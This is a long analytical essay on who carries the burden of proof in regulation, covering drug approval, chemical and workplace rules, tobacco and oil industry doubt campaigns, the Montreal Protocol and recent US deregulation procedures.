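| US workplace exposure limits since 1980 | The regulator | The regulator and public researchers | The old limit stays |

The 1962 drug law followed a near miss. Under a 1938 statute, American companies had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it after a waiting period if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object. Around 1960, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data on the sedative thalidomide, and the company still lacked approval when doctors elsewhere linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The new law required makers to show with well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's approval before selling it. The agency then reviewed more than 3,000 products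 approved under the old law and found about a thousand ineffective.

For industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the burden on the regulator. It let about 62,000 chemicals stay on the market, and the EPA had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. To make a company test a chemical, the agency generally had to show that it might pose such a risk or that a great many people were exposed to it, so the agency needed some data before it could require more. Companies had to notify the EPA of new chemicals but did not have to test them. In 2005, Congress's audit office reported that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals, and that only about 15 percent of the notices for new chemicals included any health or safety test data.

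Asbestos was the main test of this law. Breathing asbestos fibres causes lung disease and cancer, and the EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most products containing them. When it issued the ban in 1989, it expected the ban to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how it counted them, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. In 1991, a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The statute required the agency to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, and the judges held that it had not properly considered any options between a ban and doing nothing. They also faulted its treatment of asbestos substitutes, many of which, Sunstein notes, were known to cause cancer.

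The complaint about substitutes was fair, and Steel's consistency test would support it. But if ten years of work on one of the best-studied industrial poisons was not enough, the standard was probably too high for any other chemical. The EPA banned no other existing chemical under that part of the law for the next 25 years.

In 2016 Congress amended the law to drop the least-burdensome requirement, let the EPA order testing without first finding a risk, and stop companies from making new chemicals until the agency had reached a finding on them. The EPA still carries the burden of proof for chemicals already in use. In March 2024, 35 years after first trying to ban asbestos, it banned chrysotile, the only type that American companies still imported.

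The EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, separates the burdens more clearly. Under a rule headed "No data, no market", anyone who makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it with safety data, and the requirements grow with the quantity. Authorities that want to restrict a registered chemical must generally still show an unacceptable risk. Companies can be made to apply for permission and justify each use only for the most worrying substances, such as some carcinogens. Makers therefore carry the burden of production for thousands of chemicals without having to persuade regulators that each one is safe. Similarly, some AI laws now require developers to document their tests but not to seek approval.

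The value of a duty to supply data depends on how well compliance is checked. The EU's chemicals agency registers a chemical without approving the contents of its file. The law at first required the agency to examine only 5 percent of files for compliance, and the European Commission later raised this to 20 percent.

For workplaces, the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the regulator in a 1980 case about benzene, a solvent and petrol ingredient that causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the exposure limit from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to set limits for carcinogens as low as industry could manage, because no level was known to be safe. Justice Stevens, in the lead opinion, wrote that the agency must first show that the existing limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. The agency did not have to be certain, and it could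 use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. He suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death might well count as significant, but that 1 in a billion would not.

The agency did the calculation and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. It estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at the old limit would cause about 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, far above the risk in Stevens's example. Stevens's standard was reasonable, but workers remained at risk during the years the agency took to meet it. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposures above the new limit during that delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths.

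The drug system may not suit every chemical. The FDA approves a few dozen new drugs in a typical year, and a patent can repay the cost of trials, but many industrial chemicals earn too little to pay for similar testing. Still, the chemical laws show that a regulator with the burden of proof and no power to get data will rarely act, however serious the hazard.

### How often precaution is a mistake

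*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which Hansen and Tickner wrote for the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume *Late lessons from early warnings*, tests the criticism that precaution leads governments to act against hazards that aren't real. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false positive. Only four proved to be false positives: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. Most of the harm was economic, but the swine flu campaign also led to some deaths.

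About a third of the 88 alleged false alarms turned out to be real risks, and for another third the science was still unsettled. In other cases no government had acted on the alarm, or the action had replaced one risk with another. The list came largely from critics of regulation, so one would expect it to contain the best examples of false alarms. That the review confirmed so few counts in favor of its conclusion.

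However, the definition makes a false alarm hard to establish. It requires that regulators acted and that there was later at least "high confidence", which starts at 67 percent, that the suspected risk was absent. Evidence that a risk is absent is scarce. The World Health Organization's cancer agency, for example, had classified just one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Small risks also count as real. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because it damaged certain sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir, though a 1996 government assessment found no known harm to most forests.

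Tickner was also one of the Wingspread participants. That doesn't make the count wrong, but the count alone doesn't support the review's conclusion that fear of false positives is "misplaced". The costs of a safeguard against a real hazard can still exceed its benefits, and the review did not check for that mistake. Four in 88 also can't be taken as the error rate of precautionary rules, because the cases were not drawn from a list of all such rules.

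This method would miss Japan's nuclear shutdown, because the hazard was plainly real. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, all the country's nuclear stations stopped operating. Utilities burned more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that people then used less energy and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident.

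In a research brief, Neidell and colleagues give 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, and estimate that the price rise would probably have caused more deaths than the accident within four years. They reached that result by extending their estimates to the whole country. Most of the deaths they count against the accident were also due to a precaution, the evacuation. The abstract of a later version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, still reports the extra deaths in cold weather but drops the comparison with the accident.

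The comparison should weigh the extra winter deaths, along with any deaths from dirtier air, against the deaths from future accidents that the shutdown could be expected to prevent. The accident's own toll is the wrong thing to compare, because closing the other reactors could not save anyone who had already died. Neither figure measures how many future deaths the shutdown could be expected to prevent.

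Drug approval provides the longest record of the harm from delay. Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and he blamed the law for most of the decline. Critics answered that the decline had begun earlier and that other countries saw one too. Still, several medicines reached British patients years before they reached American patients, and Americans who could have used them in the meantime went without.

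Much of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more staff, in return for meeting review deadlines. Makers still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at about 56,000 years, as an extreme upper limit. The deadlines themselves may have done harm, since Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards, though FDA staff disputed some of the data.

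The standard of proof is a separate matter from the waiting time. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how high a chance of approving a useless drug the FDA should accept for different diseases, given the harm from that mistake and from rejecting a drug that works. The conventional limit is 2.5 percent. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, they put the best limit between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer, they put it between 1.2 and 1.5 percent. By their figures, the conventional limit is too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs and too lenient for prostate cancer drugs, even though the maker carries the burden of proof for both.

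## How tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for proof

American cigarettes fell outside all of these laws. The Toxic Substances Control Act excluded tobacco, and Congress gave the FDA clear power over cigarettes only in 2009. Until then, no federal agency could make a company show that its cigarettes were safe. The companies still had to worry about lawsuits, warning labels, smoking bans and customers who might quit, and they responded to each by saying that nobody had proved smoking caused disease.

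The tobacco companies' campaign is the standard example of manufactured doubt, which is uncertainty that an interested party produces or exaggerates to delay action. In rough order, the companies agreed that science should settle whether smoking caused disease, paid for research into other causes, and publicised disagreement among scientists. As the evidence against smoking grew, they asked for stronger proof and argued that governments should wait for it. An honest company might do any one of these things, so the case against the tobacco companies depends largely on what they knew at the time.

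### The Frank Statement and its research committee

In December 1953, Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that they had painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice and 44 percent developed cancer. Other researchers had already found far more heavy smokers among lung cancer patients than among other patients. The heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York that month and hired John Hill's public relations firm. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, and that paying for research could amplify the sceptics.

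On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said their responsibility for the public's health came before every other consideration in their business, and they promised to help pay for research. They also said that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, that experts disagreed about the cause, and that research pointed to many possible causes.

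Tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fund research. Its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a well-known geneticist who thought heredity explained much of cancer. Many of the committee's grants went to capable scientists for sound work that had little bearing on whether cigarettes killed people. The historian Robert Proctor, who coined the word agnotology for the study of how people produce ignorance, regards much of this research as a distraction.

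R. J. Reynolds later paid for its own medical research programme. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the physicist Frederick Seitz helped the company distribute $45 million from 1979. Some of it went to Stanley Prusiner, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions. Even excellent research of this kind can help a cigarette maker in court, because its lawyers can blame newly discovered causes of disease instead of smoking.

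In 1964, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Five years later, someone at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product", because it was the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind and a way to establish a controversy. A single memo can't show what a whole industry intended, but lawsuits later made public millions of pages of other company documents.

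### How the standard rose

By the 1990s the dispute had moved on to secondhand smoke. In 1992 the EPA combined eleven American studies of women who had never smoked and found that those married to smokers were about 19% more likely to get lung cancer than those married to non-smokers. The agency estimated that secondhand smoke caused about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American non-smokers.

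Philip Morris responded with a campaign for "sound science". It hired public relations firms to help form The Advancement for Sound Science Coalition. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2001) describes the coalition as designed to look like a grassroots organisation. In Europe, the company promoted "Good Epidemiology Practices", standards that chemical manufacturers had first proposed. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz, who reconstructed the campaign from company documents in 2001, found that Philip Morris wanted the standards to discount any relative risk of 2 or less.

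A threshold of 2 does make sense for one purpose. If an exposure multiplies the risk of a disease by *R*, the share of exposed patients who would otherwise have stayed well is roughly

(*R* − 1)/*R*.

When *R* is 2, this share is half. A patient who sues for damages with no other evidence of what caused the illness therefore needs an *R* above 2 to show that the exposure more likely than not caused it. With the EPA's figure of 1.19, the share is 16 percent, so the patient loses.

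But a regulator doesn't have to identify the patients whom the smoke made ill. If a disease kills 1 in 100 unexposed people, a relative risk of 1.19 means almost 2 extra deaths for every 1,000 people exposed. That is more than the 1 in 1,000 that Justice Stevens suggested might well be a significant risk for workers.

Small relative risks need more checking, because a modest flaw in a study can produce one. Critics also fairly complained that the EPA used a 90 percent confidence interval instead of the usual 95 percent, which made it easier to call the result significant. Both points are reasons to look for bias and do more studies, but a fixed threshold of 2 would have ruled out any smaller relative risk no matter how many studies found it.

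Another way to raise the standard of proof is to narrow the question. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* examines a foundation financed by Philip Morris International. When New Zealand legislators were considering a ban on smoking in cars, one of the foundation's grantees told them that studies had not proven that smoke "in the car" causes disease. Overwhelming evidence already showed that secondhand smoke is harmful, and being in a car does not make it safer.

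### Green's criticism from inside the industry

S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco (BAT) and a member of its board, wrote in a 1976 essay that the industry had "retreated behind impossible demands for 'scientific proof'", although nobody had ever required such proof before acting in law or politics. *What the BAT chief scientist had to say about causality* (Glantz, 2026) reprints the passage. Green thought the results would be disastrous if others adopted the same doctrine.

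He also explained that the companies denied smoking caused disease in anyone so that they could deny that a particular cigarette had injured a particular person. As a result, they were trying to make safer cigarettes while strenuously denying that safer ones were needed.

Green accepted that evidence about large groups justified concern and action, but he didn't think it could support one smoker's claim for damages. His view on damages was probably too favorable to his employer. The Surgeon General's committee had put the average male smoker's risk of lung cancer at nine to ten times a non-smoker's. At a relative risk (*R*) of 10, smoking accounts for about 90 percent of the cases among smokers, far more than a claimant in an ordinary lawsuit has to show.

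### What counted as proof of safety

Tobacco companies asked for much less evidence when they wanted to reassure smokers. In 1952, Lorillard launched Kent cigarettes with a filter it advertised as "the greatest health protection in cigarette history". Until 1956, the filter contained crocidolite, one of the most dangerous kinds of asbestos.

The evidence for "light" cigarettes was better, but still not enough. A machine that took puffs of a fixed size drew less tar from them, but many smokers who switched took deeper puffs or covered the tiny air holes in the filter with their fingers. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute published a review that found no convincing evidence of a benefit to public health.

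| Claim | Evidence | How the companies treated it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes lung cancer | Many studies of smokers, and tumours in mice | As unproved, long after 1964 |
| Secondhand smoke causes lung cancer | Many studies that found a small increase in risk | As unsound science |
| Kent's filter protects health | No studies of smokers' health | As a selling point |
| "Light" cigarettes are less harmful | Machine readings of tar | As a selling point |

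It was reasonable to hope that less tar would mean less cancer, and many public health researchers did. But the companies relied on only a plausible mechanism and a laboratory measurement for this claim, which helped sell cigarettes, after rejecting the same kind of evidence, and much other evidence, that cigarettes kill.

### The racketeering judgment

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a civil racketeering law. In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public for more than 50 years, suppressed research and destroyed documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The Center for Public Integrity's *Philip Morris uses chemical industry consultants to perpetuate light cigarette myth* reports that she ordered them to stop claiming that low-tar cigarettes reduce the risk of disease.

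Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, was more careful about dates than many later accounts. She found that the evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964, but that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report in 1964. The companies' claim that nobody had proved smoking was linked to disease was therefore easier to defend in 1954 than in 1969. But she found that the companies recognised the growing evidence internally before 1964, while publicly denying and distorting it.

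The judge found fraud in most, but not all, of the areas the government alleged, and she did not hold Liggett, the smallest of the companies, liable. In 2009 a court of appeals upheld liability for every remaining defendant except two disbanded industry bodies, but sent four issues back to her, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2009).

### Counting the evidence each side uses

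Most of this history comes from documents that lawyers and historians selected, but other researchers have checked the sources in whole sets of submissions to governments. In 2012, the British government consulted on plain packaging, which replaces the branding on cigarette packs with a standard design and large health warnings. A review of 37 studies for the Department of Health had found strong evidence that plain packs would be less appealing.

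*Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues, 2014) compared parts of two companies' submissions with the sources they cited. Experts for one company, Japan Tobacco International, had assessed 23 of the 37 studies. All 23 supported plain packaging, and the experts called all of them flawed and unreliable. The government's reviewers had rated 21 of them as medium quality and two as high.

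The tobacco companies wanted evidence of an effect on actual smoking, which nobody could observe until a country introduced plain packs. Australia was about to do so, but the industry's side had already warned that differences between markets might make Australia's results hard to apply elsewhere. One expert suggested a long trial that would assign whole cities to plain or branded packs, but smokers could have spoiled it by buying their cigarettes in a neighboring city.

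In the same consultation, the companies argued that plain packs would hurt shops and increase smuggling. Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014), in *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, obtained 74 of the sources the companies cited for these claims and found that 35 had financial links to the industry. None of the 35 was peer-reviewed, 23 were only opinion, and the companies disclosed the link in just three cases. BAT, for example, quoted a retailers' group without mentioning that BAT and two other tobacco companies funded it.

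These two studies are good evidence that the companies held their opponents' research to a higher standard than their own. They don't show that supporters of plain packaging were any more careful, because neither team checked the supporters' submissions in the same way. The British government decided in 2013 to wait for results from Australia, largely because of doubts about the evidence. Britain introduced plain packs in 2016.

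In 2014, the US FDA asked for comments on limiting flavoured e-cigarettes. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich and colleagues, 2017) compared the evidence in key comments for and against the limits, and found that opponents relied more on sources that had not been peer reviewed and that had conflicts of interest. This comparison measures how much checking the evidence needed. It doesn't show which side was right, because a source with a conflict of interest can still be correct.

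Companies can also send regulators large numbers of comments instead of evidence. Rutgers Health's *Tobacco Companies Flooded Federal Comment Process That Stalled Menthol Cigarette Ban* describes an analysis of all 246,808 comments on the FDA's 2022 proposals to ban menthol cigarettes and flavoured cigars. Form letters made up 97 percent of the menthol comments, and nearly half of those letters contained material traceable to tobacco companies. The Biden administration put off a decision after this record response, and the rules had been abandoned by the end of January 2025.

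Ninety-six percent of the people who wrote about menthol in their own words also opposed the ban, so the letters did not create the opposition. But very few of these people discussed the health evidence. An agency can learn from a quarter of a million comments that a rule is unpopular with the people who write in, but that unpopularity is not evidence about whether menthol makes it harder to quit.

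The food industry's submissions to the World Health Organization show a similar pattern. In *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy*, Lauber, McGee and Gilmore (2021) counted 114 factual claims about regulation and its alternatives in these submissions, and could identify a source for only 56. Those 56 claims drew on 39 sources, two thirds of which had industry funding or links. Only six claims rested on independent, peer-reviewed research, and Lauber and colleagues judged that all six misrepresented it to some degree.

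One of those six concerned a study of Mexico's tax on sugary drinks. A soft drink association correctly reported that purchases had fallen by an average of 6 percent, but left out that the fall had reached 12 percent by the end of the year. It also criticised the study for being observational, but did not criticise the sources it favoured in the same way.

Five trade associations made all 56 sourced claims, so the result may not hold for every food company. BeverageDaily's *Flawed findings* (2017) makes a similar objection to an earlier study, which it says treated one email exchange as typical of the global food industry.

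### What Exxon projected and what it told the public

ExxonMobil's scientists left a numerical record of the global warming they expected. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) collected every projection they could find in the company's internal documents and its scientists' journal articles from 1977 to 2003. They digitised the graphs and compared them with the temperatures that followed. A good climate model can still give a wrong projection if the estimates of future emissions are wrong, so the researchers also ran a test that allowed for this.

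Depending on the test, between 63 and 83 percent of the projections were accurate. On average, they predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C. Supran and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that nothing changes. The company's average score was between 67 and 75 percent, about as good as that of university and government scientists.

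By contrast, the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in a 1997 speech in Beijing that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. He also said that whether governments acted then or 20 years later would make little difference to temperatures in the middle of the 21st century. In 1999 he dismissed climate projections as the product of unproven models or sheer speculation.

Other parts of the fossil fuel industry did much the same. In 1995, a Mobil scientist drafted a primer for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group. The scientist wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied and that the sceptics' alternative theories were unconvincing. The coalition dropped the passage about the sceptics before circulating the primer. In 1998, a team convened by the American Petroleum Institute planned a campaign that it would consider successful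 when ordinary citizens recognised "uncertainties" in climate science.

ExxonMobil denies the accusation that it knew about climate change and hid it. Its publication record partly supports the denial, since its scientists published many of their findings in journals that anyone could read. In 2019 it also won a lawsuit in which New York State accused it of misleading investors, although that case was about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. The accuracy of the projections is clear only in hindsight, because in 1982 nobody could be sure how sensitive the climate was.

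But Raymond didn't need to be sure. Even the low end of his scientists' average range was 0.16°C per decade, so the best estimate available to him was substantial warming. He could have argued that cutting emissions cost too much without calling the projections speculation.

The oil industry readily relied on models to estimate the costs of climate policies. In *Weaponizing economics*, Benjamin Franta (2022) traced the work of consultants whom the industry paid for decades to produce these estimates. He found that their models inflated the costs and left out the benefits, and that opponents of climate laws often presented the results as independent. Economic models that forecast jobs and prices decades ahead are at least as uncertain as climate models.

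### Critics of the "merchants of doubt" account

Some of the people criticized in this history say it treats honest disagreement as bad faith. William Nierenberg, a physicist, chaired a 1983 National Academy of Sciences report on carbon dioxide, and Oreskes and Conway present him as having played down the danger for political reasons. His son Nicolas Nierenberg, with Walter and Victoria Tschinkel, went through the committee's papers and argued in 2010 that the report reflected what the committee agreed on at the time. Nicolas Nierenberg is not a neutral judge of his father's work, but the committee's papers are the right evidence to examine.

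Carl Phillips, an epidemiologist with research funding from a smokeless tobacco company, argues in *Warning* that anti-smoking activists punished researchers who disagreed with the movement's position. His best example is Michael Siegel, a well-known supporter of smoking restrictions. Other activists turned on Siegel for trying to correct misleading claims about the evidence on secondhand smoke.

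A harder case is the 2003 study in which James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat reported no significant link between secondhand smoke and deaths from lung cancer or heart disease among Californians. Tobacco companies paid for the last part of the work. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom says Glantz spent years attacking his honesty with false and misleading statements.

Readers can assess the result without deciding whether Enstrom was honest. For women who had never smoked, the study estimated the relative risk of lung cancer from having a husband who smoked at 0.99, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.37. The EPA's estimate of 1.19 falls well within that interval. The study is therefore weak evidence against the EPA's conclusion, whoever paid for it, and anyone who cited it as proof that secondhand smoke is harmless used far too low a standard of proof.

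In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), the philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue that nobody has a reliable way to identify bad dissent, and that attempts to suppress it can discourage scientists from raising legitimate objections. This is a good reason to be slow to accuse individual scientists, but it applies less to the tobacco companies, whose own documents recorded what they believed.

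### Acting before the science was complete

A government often doesn't need to know whether doubters are sincere, because the break-even calculation is the same either way. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, were releasing chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that this endangered health. The industry spent much of the next decade arguing that nobody had such evidence.

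In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to cut CFC production in half by the end of the century. Two years earlier, British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but researchers still disagreed about its cause. Aircraft were taking measurements over the continent while the diplomats met, and the first results that clearly implicated chlorine came out two weeks after the signing.

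The American government had estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, according to Sunstein's 2007 comparison of the protocol with the Kyoto climate treaty. On these figures, the protocol was worth its cost if the probability that CFCs destroy ozone was above about 0.6 percent. If the benefits had been only a tenth as large, this break-even probability would still have been under 6 percent, and the evidence put the actual probability far higher.

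The same reasoning doesn't justify every climate treaty. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes, while fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. Sunstein concluded that the Kyoto Protocol, unlike the Montreal Protocol, would have cost the United States more than the country stood to gain.

The negotiators also planned for the possibility that they were wrong by requiring governments to review the limits against new scientific evidence at least every four years, starting in 1990. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. At the first review, the governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and two years later they changed the deadline for rich countries to 1996.

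## Repealing United States rules with less evidence than adopting them

Few American regulations have a review date like the Montreal Protocol's. A federal agency that wants to remove a rule normally has to follow the same procedure it used to adopt it, so the formal burden is the same. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and explains its decision. Anyone the decision harms can ask a court to overturn it. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes how the administration has avoided much of this procedure, mostly to weaken or delay rules.

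### What the Supreme Court requires

The leading case on repeals is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seat belts, which it expected to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The Reagan administration rescinded the order in 1981, before it took effect. The department said it could no longer be sure that the rule would save many lives, because carmakers planned to use automatic belts that people could detach.

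The industry argued that courts should treat a repeal like a decision not to regulate, which they barely review. The Supreme Court disagreed and required "a reasoned analysis for the change". All nine justices faulted the department for never considering a rule that required airbags. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, since many people would leave them attached out of habit. The Court accepted that agencies must often act under uncertainty, but it wanted the department to explain why this uncertainty led to repeal.

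*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) concerned the Federal Communications Commission's decision in 2004 to start treating a single unscripted swear word on television as indecent, after long tolerating it. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that an agency must acknowledge a change of policy and give good reasons for it, but doesn't have to show that these are better than the reasons for the old policy. The agency must explain more fully if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one, or if people have relied heavily on the old one.

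The commission in *Fox* was making its policy stricter without studies showing that a stray expletive harms children. Scalia didn't demand any, because nobody could readily run an experiment to test this. The standard is therefore equally lenient to an agency that adopts a safeguard on thin evidence and to a successor that repeals one, though both must give reasons that fit the evidence they have.

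### The White House memo of October 2025

Before agencies publish important rules, they must send them to a White House office that checks the expected costs and benefits. In October 2025 this Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, or OIRA, issued a memo, M-25-36, that made the process faster and lighter for repeals:

| | Adopting a rule | Repealing a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit on White House review | 90 days | 28 days, or 14 if the agency considers the rule plainly unlawful |
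| Public comment | Normally before the rule takes effect | None, if the agency considers the rule plainly unlawful |
| Separate consultation with states and tribes | Expected if the rule may affect them | Presumed unnecessary |

OIRA justified the shorter reviews by arguing that long procedures discourage agencies from acting at all. That is a fair complaint, but long procedures delay new safeguards as well as repeals. OIRA allowed itself more time for complex repeals, but it gave no reason to think that checking the effects of removing a rule takes a third as long as checking the effects of adopting one.

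The route for repealing unlawful rules relies on the "good cause" exception in the 1946 act, which lets an agency skip public comment when, for instance, comment is unnecessary. OIRA argued that no comment could make an unlawful rule lawful. It told agencies to repeal a rule if they were convinced it was unlawful and had "a reasonably good chance" of winning in court, even if no court had already struck the rule down.

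This assumes the agency's conclusion is right before comments can test it. A commenter might show that the agency had misread the statute, or that a small amendment would fix the problem. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) argues that an agency with a new reading of a statute usually still has choices to make, and owes the public an explanation of them. It also found that few agencies had used this route so far.

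OIRA also encouraged agencies to count "liberty" as a benefit of repeal, measuring the gain in private freedom where they could and describing it in words where they couldn't. Stawasz objects in *OIRA's Bad Benefit-Cost Analysis* that this counts the same benefit twice. If a factory no longer has to buy a filter, the money it saves is already a benefit of the repeal, so agencies shouldn't add its freedom not to buy the filter as a second one.

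According to Stawasz's figures, the fiscal year 2023 rules whose effects OIRA reported in dollars had benefits estimated at no less than $49 billion and costs estimated at no more than $19 billion. To justify repealing all of them, the unmeasured benefit of extra liberty would have to be worth more than the $30 billion difference.

OIRA also suggests that if an agency's records show few violations of a rule, the agency can reasonably argue that the rule was never needed. This argument is even weaker, because there may be few violations precisely because the rule works, just as drivers may slow down because of the town council's speed limit.

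Lighter checking of repeals is much older than the memo. Bagley and Revesz (2006), in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, trace it to 1981, when President Reagan set up the White House review. An official at the time described the review's purpose as a "rebuttable presumption against regulation". President Clinton's 1993 order covered repeals too, but Bagley and Revesz argue that OIRA kept examining them less closely than new rules.

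The main example is a 2002 EPA rule that relaxed the conditions under which old power plants and factories had to install modern pollution controls. The EPA called the effects too small for a formal cost-benefit analysis and predicted cleaner air based on anecdotes from four industry groups. OIRA asked for a fuller analysis and gave up when the EPA said it lacked the data. Most of the state officials who answered a survey by Congress's audit office expected pollution to rise.

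The same audit office had also looked at a year of OIRA's reviews, which is better evidence of a habit than a single case. Bagley and Revesz report that it found 17 rules that OIRA had significantly changed, 14 of them from the EPA. In the EPA's rules, OIRA removed or delayed requirements, chose cheaper options or sent back the calculations. It did not make any of those rules stricter to gain larger benefits.

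### Counting the costs and leaving out the benefits

Sunstein (2020), in *On Neglecting Regulatory Benefits*, calls the underlying mistake "benefit neglect". In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to add no net regulatory costs that year and to eliminate two rules for each new one. Sunstein imagines a department that could issue three rules, each with costs of $200 million and benefits of $500 million. The order would have forbidden these rules and allowed the department to do nothing, even though together the rules would leave the country $900 million better off. In 2025 the president raised the number of rules to eliminate for each new one from two to ten.

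By Sunstein's calculation from OIRA's reports, the net benefits of new rules fell from about $5.6 billion in 2017 to $0.3 billion in 2018 and $1.8 billion in 2019. The order may well have caused some of this decline, but the figures alone don't show how much. Net benefits were also only $1.6 billion in 2003, when no such order was in force.

In January 2026 the EPA left out benefits more directly, announcing that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, or soot, until it had more confidence in the modelling. It said its earlier figures had given a false sense of precision. But it kept estimating companies' costs in dollars, and those estimates are forecasts too. An agency that doubts a benefit estimate can publish a wide range. If it publishes no figure, a reader who sees $500 million in costs and a blank for benefits may well treat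 the blank as zero.

The 2024 limit on soot shows how much money and how many lives an analysis can leave out when it omits benefits. The EPA had lowered the permitted annual average from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. It expected that in 2032 this would cost about $590 million and bring benefits of roughly $22 billion to $46 billion, mainly by preventing up to 4,500 early deaths. Repealing the limit saves $590 million if only costs count, but loses more than $21 billion, even on the low estimate, if benefits count as well.

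Suppose someone doubts that soot does any harm at these levels. On the low estimate of benefits, the break-even probability is 0.59/22, or about 2.7 percent, so the stricter limit would be worth its cost even if there were a 97 percent chance that it did no good. The Clean Air Act doesn't allow the EPA to consider cost when it sets this limit, but the comparison is still a fair test of whether repeal would make people better off.

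President Trump's May 2025 order on "Gold Standard Science" should in principle prevent this kind of imbalance. It requires agencies to use science that is reproducible, transparent and clear about its uncertainties, and it applies to repeals as well as new rules. However, it discourages overly precautionary assumptions but not overly optimistic ones. It also told agencies to review actions taken under President Biden, but not those of earlier administrations.

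In July 2025, the EPA proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The proposal drew on a report that five researchers, chosen by the energy secretary, had written in about two months. More than 85 scientists published a rebuttal, arguing that the report used evidence selectively and misrepresented it. The EPA completed the repeal in February 2026 but based it on a new reading of the Clean Air Act instead of the report, and a legal argument doesn't have to meet any standard for science.

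Vanderbilt Law School's *A Smarter Approach to Deregulation* describes a more careful way to cut costs, proposed by the economist Kip Viscusi and Sydney Schoonover. Agencies would rank rules by benefits per dollar of cost and repeal the lowest-ranked first. Viscusi and Schoonover applied this method to six environmental rules that the administration wanted to repeal or weaken, and found that the rules had total net benefits of more than $2.7 trillion. The ratio of benefits to costs ranged from 2 to 1 for a rule on gas turbines to almost 25 to 1 for a rule on fossil fuel power plants.

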